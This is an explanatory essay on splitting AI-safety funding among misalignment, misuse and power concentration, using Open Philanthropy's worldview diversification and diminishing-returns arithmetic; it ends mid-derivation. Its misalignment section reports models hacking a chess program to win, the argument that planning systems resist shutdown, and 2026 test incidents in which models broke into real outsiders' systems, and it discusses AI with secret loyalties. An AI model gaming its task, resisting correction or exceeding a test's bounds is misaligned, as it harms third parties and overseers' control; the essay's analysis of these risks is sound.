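# Dividing resources among AI misalignment, misuse and power concentration by credence in rival worldviews

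## Three kinds of AI risk and one budget

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly worry about three outcomes. AI systems might escape human control, people might use AI to cause mass harm, or a small group might use it to take power and keep it. Money and skilled staff are scarce, and the people who allocate them disagree about which outcome deserves the most. One response is to divide resources among the three in proportion to how plausible each underlying view is. The general approach is usually called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one way of spending.

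Treating the three as separate problems is fairly recent. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it described the problem mainly as AI with goals at odds with human interests. It did not list AI-enabled power grabs separately until mid-2025, in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025).

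### Misalignment

Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend, at worst taking control from humans. It arises because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and the result can differ from what they intended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives two small cases. Some models, told only to win at chess, hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. Another system, trained to win a video game race, learned to go for a coin that had always been on the route. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system still went for it and sometimes lost the race.

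The argument that misalignment could lead to catastrophe starts with companies wanting systems that can carry out long plans, because such systems would be very valuable. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown or retraining. So a system planning towards an unintended goal has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. If the system is capable enough, and companies have deployed millions of copies of it across the economy, people may be unable to regain control.

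Every step is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, sets out three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and be deployed somewhere that gives them the opportunity to do so. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

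Tests in 2026 produced real cases of the first step, behaviour that nobody intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had already examined four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. It judged the models reckless and found that they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models also got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

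None of these incidents was a bid for power. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, and the models were running without the safeguards that released versions have. The incidents are better evidence that developers cannot yet reliably get the behaviour they intend or spot failures beforehand. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

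Work on misalignment includes alignment audits that search a model for hidden or unintended objectives, monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and research on training. Anthropic found, for instance, that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning it had seen in these incidents.

### Misuse

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Biology is the main worry in 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*. An engineered pandemic could be far more infectious and lethal than a natural one, and AI could give many more people the expertise to create one. Even the worst cyberattack would fall well short of causing extinction, but it might give the attackers access to something deadlier, such as a nuclear arsenal. The culprits could be states in an arms race, or terrorists who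 steal a model, bypass a model's safeguards or download a freely available one.

It is hard to say how close the biological danger is. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still difficult to tell how much the need for physical materials and equipment holds novices back.

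The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, but AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attacks show that people will use AI to attack others when it is cheap and available, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could use it to start a pandemic.

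To reduce misuse, AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and can limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. Other work takes place outside the AI industry, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen unnoticed. Lawmakers could also make developers liable for foreseeable harm.

### Power concentration

Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain extreme and lasting power over everyone else. Rulers and plotters have generally needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI that could do those people's jobs would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears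 to work as intended while serving one person's ends. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, describes a further danger, that a few people gain exclusive access to the capabilities a coup would need.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes two routes besides a coup. AI companies might come to supply most of a government's revenue, leaving it with little economic reason to look after its citizens. Or people might lose the ability to see what is happening and organise against it, perhaps because they rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, and 80,000 Hours calls the economic ones quite speculative.

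Leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That gap is one precondition for a small group using AI to take power, but it falls far short of a power grab, and there can be good reasons to hold back a dangerous model. There is less direct evidence for power concentration than for misalignment or misuse. The report has sections on malicious use and loss of control, but none on small groups taking power.

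People who work on power concentration audit models for secret loyalties and study how to train AI to obey the law. Others want stronger protection for whistleblowers, or contracts between AI companies and governments that keep any one party from gaining too much influence.

### Work that serves more than one risk

The three kinds of risk can be hard to tell apart. A general who uses AI to stage a coup is misusing it in the everyday sense, but the coup belongs under power concentration because its aim is lasting power. An AI system with a secret loyalty would look much like a misaligned one to anyone who didn't know about the loyalty.

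Some work therefore reduces several risks. Alignment audits make it harder for anyone, human or AI, to tamper with a system's objectives. Information security, which means keeping intruders and rogue insiders away from models and the computers that run them, probably helps with the widest range of risks. It can stop terrorists from stealing a model and repurposing it, and it makes it harder for an insider to secretly alter the training process and plant a loyalty. Security also helps with misalignment. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. A funder with a separate budget for each risk has to decide which budget to use for such work.

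### Who has to divide resources

A foundation divides grants, an AI company's safety staff divide their own hours and the company's computing power, and government institutes divide testing teams and research programmes. Alignment and security compete for a company's staff time and computing power, and both appear in the title of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a response to the summer's incidents. Government institutes have many areas to choose from. The first chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) alone has separate headings for loss of control, downstream effects on society and secure places to run tests.

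Someone choosing a career, however, needs a ranking more than a set of percentages, because most people can hold only one job at a time. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* offers a ranking headed by loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power.

### Credence, expected value and the next dollar

Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 100%, in a claim or worldview. When a good forecaster has a 70% credence in rain, it stays dry about three times in ten. Nobody can check credences this way for a catastrophe that happens once or never, which is one reason well-informed people's credences about AI stay so far apart.

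Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one grant will certainly save 80 lives, while another has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second grant has the higher expected value, 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives, even though it will probably save nobody. Most work on preventing AI catastrophes similarly has a small chance of doing a lot of good.

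The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar spent in an area, given what is already spent there. It usually falls as spending rises, because funders pick the best projects first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

Suppose the first $1 million spent on a large problem does 10 units of good, the second does 9, the third 8 and so on. Other donors have already given $7 million, so the next million will do 3 units. A smaller problem has no funding, and its first million would do 6 units, the second 5 and the third 4. A new donor should put the first $3 million into the smaller problem, even though the larger one matters more overall. After that, the next million would do 3 units of good in either.

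This reasoning underlies the advice in Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. In AI, most work to date has gone into misalignment, according to Forethought's *Donate*, while 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration. But the first dollar in a neglected area does a lot of good only if someone has a good use for it, and 80,000 Hours says that nobody yet knows what works against power concentration and that clumsy efforts could backfire. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

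### A funder with $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on AI risk and gives misalignment a weight of 50, misuse 30 and power concentration 20. These numbers are invented, and later examples reuse them. To get the weights, the funder multiplies the probability that each risk will be the one that determines the outcome by how much is at stake if it is, then scales the results to add up to 100.

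Very different beliefs can produce the same weights. The table shows two invented funders. Both assume that exactly one of the three risks will prove decisive, and both score the stakes from 1 to 10.

| Risk | Funder A: credence × stakes | Funder B: credence × stakes | Product for both | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 40% × 5 | 20% × 10 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Misuse | 40% × 3 | 60% × 2 | 1.2 | 30 |
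| Power concentration | 20% × 4 | 20% × 4 | 0.8 | 20 |

Funder A thinks misalignment and misuse are equally likely to be decisive. Funder B thinks misuse is three times as likely as misalignment but only a fifth as bad.

A risk's likelihood and its stakes can differ in real assessments too. Misuse has already done tangible harm, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe such as loss of control are still poorly understood. Surveys often combine likelihood and stakes. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much various scenarios concerned them. 73% reported substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share reported that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their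 populations. But the researchers, quoted by 80,000 Hours, say they could not separate respondents who thought a scenario especially likely from those who thought it especially disastrous, so a funder can't take budget weights directly from such results.

If the funder spends in proportion to the weights, misalignment gets $50 million, misuse $30 million and power concentration $20 million. If the funder acts only on its best guess, misalignment gets all $100 million. The split needs some defence, since it sends half the money to risks that the funder considers less important. The weights also don't settle the amounts, because they measure how much each risk matters, not how much good the next dollar would do. When is a split better than acting only on the best guess, and what should determine the shares?

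## Worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy

The term worldview diversification comes from Open Philanthropy, which faced this question over a much wider range of causes. It grew out of the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. They started without a fixed idea of what to fund. Most people told them to focus on their passions, Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, but the advice didn't get them very far. So they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a team that would compare causes and recommend grants. That team became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

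Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, supported several very different causes. Many of its comparisons depended on questions that nobody could settle. He used the term "worldviews" for the rival sets of beliefs behind the possible answers, and thought that some of these beliefs might be impossible to evaluate.

Campaigns to get hens out of cages show how a worldview mixes facts, values and methods. How many hens a campaign frees is a factual question, how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's is a moral one, and whether to move millions of dollars based on a rough guess is a question of method. Karnofsky thought these strands were sometimes very hard to separate. Worldviews about AI mix them too. Someone who puts misalignment first may believe that AI systems will soon be able to resist human control, that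 future generations matter a great deal, and that it is reasonable to act on arguments about unprecedented events, and a critic could reject any one of these beliefs.

### The case for backing one worldview

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for each cent.

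If a hen-year is worth as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year is worth 100 hen-years, they still do 100 times as much, but if hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good. The two options do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and it would be quite a coincidence if the right figure were close to that.

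With perfect information, then, a funder would probably find that one worldview is a much better guide than the others. Without it, the funder can still look for the best bet, which may not be the worldview most likely to be true. If acting on one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as acting on its rivals, a 1% chance that it is right is enough to make it the best bet.

This argument assumes a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the expected amount of good done and accepts the risk of achieving nothing. Investors rarely think this way, because losing everything hurts them more than doubling their money helps. Karnofsky saw no philanthropic equivalent of bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, so it couldn't justify dividing its money merely by saying that a mixed portfolio is safer.

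### Why Open Philanthropy divided its money anyway

Karnofsky's defence depends on two conditions: deep uncertainty about which worldview is best, and strongly diminishing returns to spending on any one of them.

Karnofsky thought that any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best if he and his colleagues reasoned better about the information they already had. Intelligent people knew the arguments for each one and still rejected it. He also distrusted estimating a probability and a payoff for each worldview and multiplying them. Some people would bet on the far future even if there were a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were misguided, because the payoff would be so large if they were sound. Karnofsky instead treated the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value.

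His case for splitting depends heavily on that judgement. He conceded that if one worldview points to opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest, this probably outweighs diminishing returns. Anyone who trusts the explicit multiplication will therefore find his case much weaker.

He thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in an area such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that spending much more would add comparatively little. If so, spreading the money can do more expected good than concentrating it, even when one worldview looks better than the others.

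Another of Karnofsky's arguments treats worldviews as the values of different people, rather than as competing guesses about the same thing. Some of these people care as deeply about animals as about humans, others don't care about animals at all, and no amount of learning would change their minds. Suppose they negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, agreeing on rules before any of them knows who will end up rich. They might well agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest will put some of it into each of the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's rough figures, the person who gets rich then does about half as much good by their own standards as they could have done alone, while the others end up far better off by theirs. He proposed that a large funder should act as if it had signed such an agreement.

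The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous as a way to choose principles of justice, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his version differs. His version also depends on diminishing returns, as his other argument does. If additional money never became less useful to the animal advocate, the advocate would lose much more than half by sharing it.

The remaining reasons are practical. A funder with staff in many fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change, an advantage economists call option value. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind on three important issues, so further changes were plausible. Such a funder can also help donors with different views and apply lessons from one field to another. Working on many long shots also makes the funder's record easier to judge. If ten very different bets all fail, that is some evidence of bad judgement, whereas one failed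 bet is very little evidence.

Karnofsky thought the approach suited relatively large funders. He thought it made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tended to fund each cause until returns fell off sharply or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. It had no formula for dividing the money, and the approach did not imply equal shares.

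### One metric or several buckets

Karnofsky tried to make the approach more systematic in an update on cause prioritisation, which Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* lists under January 2018. The update covers three worldviews, one long-termist and two near-termist. Long-termists judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. Near-termists look for benefits over a shorter period. Those with a human-centric view give animals no weight, while those with an animal-inclusive view give most relevant species at least 1% as much weight as humans.

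He contrasted two ways to divide money among them. Under what he called the default approach, a funder picks one metric for everything, such as lives improved per dollar, adjusted for the size of the improvement. Staff estimate how each cause would score on that metric at different budgets. The funder then makes a grant if it beats the "last dollar", meaning the least valuable thing the money would otherwise pay for, and saves the money if it doesn't.

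Moral uncertainty enters this calculation as a probability. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. The expected weight of a chicken is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens is therefore worth as much as one that helps 1,500 people, so it beats a grant that helps 1,000 people. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worth less than the 1,000-person grant because it is equivalent to helping only 500 people.

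The answer depends on the unit used. The calculation took one human life as its unit, but a funder could just as well use one chicken life and ask how many chickens a human is worth. The answer is 100 on the animal-inclusive view and some astronomical number on the human-centric view, for which the table uses an invented figure of one billion to keep the sums finite.

| Unit and grant | Value if the animal-inclusive view is right (50%) | Value if the human-centric view is right (50%) | Expected value |
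|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives: help 300,000 chickens | 3,000 | 0.0003 | about 1,500 |
| Human lives: help 1,000 humans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chicken lives: help 300,000 chickens | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Chicken lives: help 1,000 humans | 100,000 | 1 trillion | about 500 billion |

Both halves of the table use the same credences and grants, but changing the unit from human lives to chicken lives makes the grant for humans look better than the grant for chickens. The life used as the unit has the same value under both views, so all the variation falls on the other one. In human units, the larger numbers appear under the animal-inclusive view, while in chicken units, the huge ones appear under the human-centric view. Averaging a ratio and then inverting the result is not the same as inverting the ratio first and then averaging. The average value of a chicken is about 0.005 humans,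 which suggests that a human is worth 200 chickens, but the average value of a human, calculated directly, is about 500 million chickens.

Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive because it implies that people who count animals see more value at stake in the world as a whole. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing it. The two views may be incommensurable, meaning that they involve different kinds of value with no conversion rate between them.

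Karnofsky also objected that the default approach assumes a method that some worldviews reject. Some people give animals no weight because they distrust made-up moral weights and prefer conventional judgement when they know so little. The default approach tests their view by writing down moral weights and multiplying them. Near-termists who are suspicious of speculation about the distant future face the same problem, because a speculative estimate of that future's value will usually dominate the calculation. He couldn't think of a procedure that would be fair to both sides.

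The default approach would also tend to put nearly all the money behind one worldview. If only near-term causes were considered, that would probably be the animal-inclusive worldview, and Open Philanthropy's reputation would then depend on a few small and unusual fields. If long-termism were considered too, the money would shift towards work whose results nobody can observe for decades, if ever, so the organisation would struggle to learn from its mistakes.

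His last objection is that the default approach can lead a funder to reject exceptional opportunities. Suppose a funder is dividing $100 million between cage-free campaigns, which improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and GiveWell's top charities, which improve one human year for $500. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% as much as a human year, the campaigns do the equivalent of improving five human years per dollar, making them 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities. Then someone discovers a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. That is two human years per dollar, about 1,000 times better than the usual human-focused grant but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a funder following the default approach would reject it.

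Karnofsky thought the funder should pay for the treatment. He appealed to what he called the outlier opportunities principle, under which a funder should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one plausible worldview's standards to do a huge, unusual amount by another's. Here the animal advocates lose 1% of their budget. He admitted the principle is hard to apply. It might favour at least a small programme for every plausible worldview, since the first few million dollars would pay for staff and the very best grants.

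Open Philanthropy's alternative to a single metric was to divide its capital into buckets and spend each by the standards of one worldview. In the simplest version, half the money would go wherever it helped humans most and half wherever it did the most good with animals included. Nobody would need to decide how much a chicken's welfare counts relative to a human's. A long-termist grant would only have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar spent from the long-termist bucket. Karnofsky called the equal split blunt and unprincipled, but he thought it eased most of the problems with the default approach, and he used it as a starting point.

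### What sets the size of a bucket

Credence is the obvious basis for sizing buckets unequally. Karnofsky suggested making each bucket roughly proportional to the probability that the funder would endorse that worldview after long reflection. He called this a major and subjective judgement.

Dividing money by credence alone ignores how much good it could do under each worldview. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A were right. Dividing by credence gives B 20% of the money. In expected value, A scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B scores 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so B would get all of it unless returns fall steeply. Karnofsky expected to compromise by giving B more than 20% but less than the calculation implied. However, the 1,000-fold difference can only be calculated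 by comparing the two worldviews on one scale, which is impossible if they are incommensurable. He recognised this problem and was unsure how far it applied, which was one reason for the compromise.

Another approach treats the worldviews as people who can make deals. A long-termist and a near-termist might agree that the long-termist gets extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing this century turns out to be above one level, and the near-termist gets extra if it turns out to be below another. Both could gain, because each would have more money when it was most useful by their own standards.

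Karnofsky extended this to deals that nobody made, which he called fairness agreements. If long-termists and near-termists would have agreed to such terms before anyone had studied the risks, a funder can honour the terms now. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave an extreme example in Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Representatives of the three worldviews each receive a third of the money before they know anything about the world. They then discover that the largest threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of hitting. It would seem unfair for the long-termist to keep a full third, because beforehand the long-termist would gladly have promised to give up money in a safe world in return for more in a dangerous one.

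It is hard to decide what the three would have expected. Whether there is more or less suffering on factory farms than one should have predicted depends on when the imagined deal took place and what people knew then. Cotra's favourite solution was to use what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy believed when they started around 2010, and to move money towards whatever had surprised them since. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, asked why anyone should privilege those people's views at that date, and Cotra didn't have a tidy answer. In her notes she had suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money this way. Agreements about the future avoid the problem, since everyone can state their expectations now. In her example, long-termists would get more if AI risk proved larger or easier to reduce than Open Philanthropy currently thought.

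Karnofsky also reasoned that if two worldviews seem equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy follows one of them, a funder has a reason to favour the other.

Some money was meant for practical needs that didn't depend on which worldview was right. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work for about five years. He thought smaller programmes would struggle to attract good advisers and staff, and that skills in funding science and policy would be useful under any worldview.

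### Different goals or different beliefs

The method a funder should use depends on the kind of disagreement it faces, and the 2018 update distinguishes two. Worldviews can be like people or groups with fundamentally different goals, who can trade and make agreements with one another. They can also be different beliefs about facts, to which a funder can assign probabilities in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

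People can give chickens no weight for moral or factual reasons. One person might think that people have special obligations to other humans, while another might think that chickens aren't conscious. Karnofsky treated the second view as a factual claim, for which he considered the default approach appropriate. Under that approach, a funder who is 30% sure that chickens are conscious can multiply the estimated benefits to chickens by 0.3. But no discovery about chicken brains would settle whether people owe more to their own species. For that disagreement, Karnofsky found it more natural to imagine two parties who want different things and have to share the money.

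People who disagree only about facts want the same outcome, so they should be willing to pool their money, and new evidence should move the whole budget. The amount each view receives doesn't matter in itself, so any case for splitting has to come from something like diminishing returns. When people disagree about goals, evidence may never bring them together, and it makes sense to ask about fair shares and bargaining. The default approach suits disagreements about facts, while fairness agreements suit disagreements about goals.

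Most worldviews combine both kinds of disagreement, and Open Philanthropy never fully settled which treatment to give each. In 2016 Karnofsky had suggested that a funder unsure which applied could estimate the chance that two worldviews share a common scale, work out the best division of money if they do and the best division if they don't, and weight the two divisions by the probability of each case.

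### The planned shares and the final decision

Karnofsky tentatively concluded that, over the next one to five years, long-termist buckets would together receive the largest allocation, at least 50% of all available capital. He was still sceptical of some of the moral theory behind long-termism, but he thought the stakes would be enormous if it was right, and he saw unusually strong opportunities that other donors were neglecting.

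About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which meant clearly helping people in need without relying on exotic or speculative arguments. Karnofsky said he would be uncomfortable giving little or nothing to such work while putting a fortune into topics like AI. He never found a fully satisfying explanation for this, but one he tried was that people reasonably trust a funder more when it makes costly gifts that are obviously meant to help. Other board members mostly didn't share that reasoning but had the same intuition. The 10% figure was chosen by feel. Less than 1% seemed clearly too small to him, and more than 50% seemed clearly too large if other grants looked likely to do far more good.

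He divided the 10% into two equal parts. One would pay out 5% of the organisation's total giving every year, and the other could be spent whenever it would do most good. After adjustments to avoid a sudden change from the year before, GiveWell's top charities were allocated $75 million for 2017. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial share, but its size was undecided. The update gives no formula for turning credences into these percentages, and Karnofsky warned that all of them could change dramatically.

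Open Philanthropy planned for interested staff members to write down their preferred allocations and perhaps enter their credences in a shared spreadsheet. They would then discuss their differences and report the main disagreements and the median answers, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. On AI, at least, Tuna describes relying heavily on colleagues. At first she did not share their sense of urgency, and she says that no single argument changed her mind. She came to share it as evidence of AI progress accumulated and because she trusted the people closest to the work.

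By early 2021 the scheme had become looser. Cotra told Wiblin and Harris that Open Philanthropy was moving towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate each bucket's cost-effectiveness in its own units, then consider how quickly they would learn from results and how easily they might be fooling themselves. They would argue about each bucket until they reached a decision.

### The current statement

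Coefficient Giving published a new explanation of the approach with its change of name, according to Jeremy Klemin in the organisation's newsletter. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews:

- Global health and wellbeing, which generally favours measurable gains in people's lives, often among the world's poorest.
- Global catastrophic risk, which aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
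- Scientific and technological progress, which favours improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other.
- The animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern to other animals.

The third was not a worldview in 2018, when Karnofsky wanted science funding mainly for practical reasons.

In 2016 Karnofsky wasn't sure how far different worldviews were incommensurable, and he focused much of his argument on expected value. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, though it admits this is a controversial philosophical position. It generally allocates resources by how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, rather than by comparing them on one metric. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard, and it claims no precise formula for the balance. Without published weights, outsiders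 can't check whether its spending matches its credences.

Coefficient Giving still compares some causes with one another. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". Equalising returns across causes requires a common measure of good, and the organisation doubts that one exists for all four worldviews. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if it equalises returns mainly within each worldview and sets the shares between worldviews by judgement.

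Coefficient Giving's leaders don't always agree on which considerations belong in a comparison of cost-effectiveness and which belong under worldview diversification. In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The most important reason for choosing GiveWell was to bring the two organisations' standards for cost-effectiveness closer together, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Berger also saw a modest extra benefit in worldview diversification, since the grants are safer and rest on better evidence than much of the organisation's other work. A colleague thought the comparison of cost-effectiveness already covered those advantages.

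### Three AI risks in one worldview

Misalignment, misuse and power concentration all fall mainly under one of the four worldviews, global catastrophic risk. *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving's description of its AI fund, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control in one sentence, followed by "other problems". According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the same senior grantmaker leads its work on AI safety and biosecurity. A funder who divides money among the three AI risks by credence is therefore extending the method to choices that Open Philanthropy made inside a single bucket.

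In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in February 2021, someone asked Cotra whether the organisation also used buckets at that level, for example for people who expect transformative AI soon and people who expect it later. Cotra replied that it had no firmly articulated worldview divisions beyond the original three. Opportunities within a worldview could still receive different amounts of money depending on how quickly they produced feedback, how much they risked self-delusion, and how far they depended on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

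Berger describes Coefficient Giving's "diversified approach to AI giving", which follows no single theory of how to make AI go well and favors work that seems useful in many possible futures. One team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others work by theme and hedge across timelines. But Coefficient Giving does not describe fixed shares for misalignment, misuse and power concentration based on its credence in each.

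Some reasons for diversifying apply just as well at this smaller scale. Staff who know all three fields can change direction quickly, and each field may run short of good projects. Cotra thought diminishing returns were a better reason to spread money within a worldview than across worldviews. A committed long-termist believes the future is so much larger than the present that the next dollar should never go to near-term causes, however much long-termists have already spent. But the same person might think AI a bigger problem than pandemics and still fund both, because after enough spending on AI, the next dollar would do more good in biosecurity.

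Incommensurability is harder to apply to AI risks. People who worry about misalignment and people who worry about misuse often both want humanity to survive and flourish, but disagree about what is most likely to prevent that. This is a disagreement about facts, such as whether AI can help a novice start a pandemic or whether training can make AI systems reliably obey. For questions like these, Karnofsky's own distinction favours using probabilities and expected value over dividing resources into separate buckets. Power concentration also raises a moral question. A lasting dictatorship might leave billions of people alive, and two funders who agree on every probability could still disagree about how bad that would be compared with extinction.

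## When splitting the money does the most expected good

If the disagreement about AI risk is purely factual, a funder should look for the division of money that does the most expected good. That division depends on how quickly returns diminish in each area and how much everyone else is spending there.

### Why investors diversify

Investors spread their money to reduce variance, which measures how widely the possible results scatter around the average. Suppose two independent ventures each have a 50% chance of doubling an investor's money and a 50% chance of losing it all. An investor who puts $100,000 into one venture has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing, but splitting the money equally between the two lowers that chance to 25%. The average result is $100,000 either way, so splitting reduces the risk without reducing the expected return.

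Now suppose the ventures are charities, and $100,000 given to either has a 50% chance of saving 200 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The average is 100 lives whether or not the donor splits the money. Splitting reduces both the chance that nobody is saved and the chance that 200 people are. A donor who counts every life equally has no reason to prefer either option. If one charity would save 220 lives when it succeeds, splitting the money evenly saves 105 lives on average, while giving it all to that charity saves 110.

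In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), Ozy and Scott debated whether donors should split their donations among charities. Scott thought people confuse two reasons for doing so, which he called disaster aversion and low-hanging fruit. Disaster aversion is an investor's reason, and it makes sense for someone who has to live on the money. Low-hanging fruit means diminishing returns, which can apply to charity too.

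Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, defends a similar distinction against recent work in decision theory that treats some risk aversion as rational. Snowden argues that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing between gambles that affect others. Not all philosophers agree that someone can reasonably hold both attitudes. *Counterfactual Giving* describes its author as holding both, preferring a secure retirement to a gamble on a richer one, but a 70% chance of funding 2,000 scholarships to the certainty of funding 1,000.

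A risk-neutral funder who splits money among AI risks needs a reason other than playing it safe. If the worldviews disagree only about facts, that reason can't be incommensurable values, which leaves diminishing returns.

### Constant, logarithmic and power-law returns

The invented funder has $100 million and weights of 50 for misalignment, 30 for misuse and 20 for power concentration. An area's weight is w, and the amount spent on it, in millions of dollars, is x. We assume for now that nobody else is spending anything. However returns change with spending, the funder can test a division by asking whether moving a dollar from one area to another would do more good. If returns diminish, the best division is the one where the next dollar would do equal good in every area that gets money.

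With constant returns, the good done is w × x, so each dollar does 50, 30 or 20 units of good, however much the funder has already spent. Misalignment should therefore get everything, which yields 50 × 100 = 5,000 units. Dividing the money 50/30/20 yields 50 × 50 + 30 × 30 + 20 × 20 = 3,800 units, or 24% less.

With logarithmic returns, the good done is w × ln x, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. The next dollar does w/x units of good, so the best division satisfies

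50/x₁ = 30/x₂ = 20/x₃

This holds only if spending is proportional to the weights, so the funder should spend $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. The rule "fund in proportion to credence" comes from this case and is exactly right if returns are logarithmic and all three risks have equal stakes, since the weights are then just credences.

Returns might also follow a power law, where spending x dollars on an area does w × x^a units of good for some a between 0 and 1. The next dollar then does a × w × x^(a−1) units of good. Setting this equal across areas makes x^(1−a) proportional to w, so each area's share is proportional to w^(1/(1−a)).

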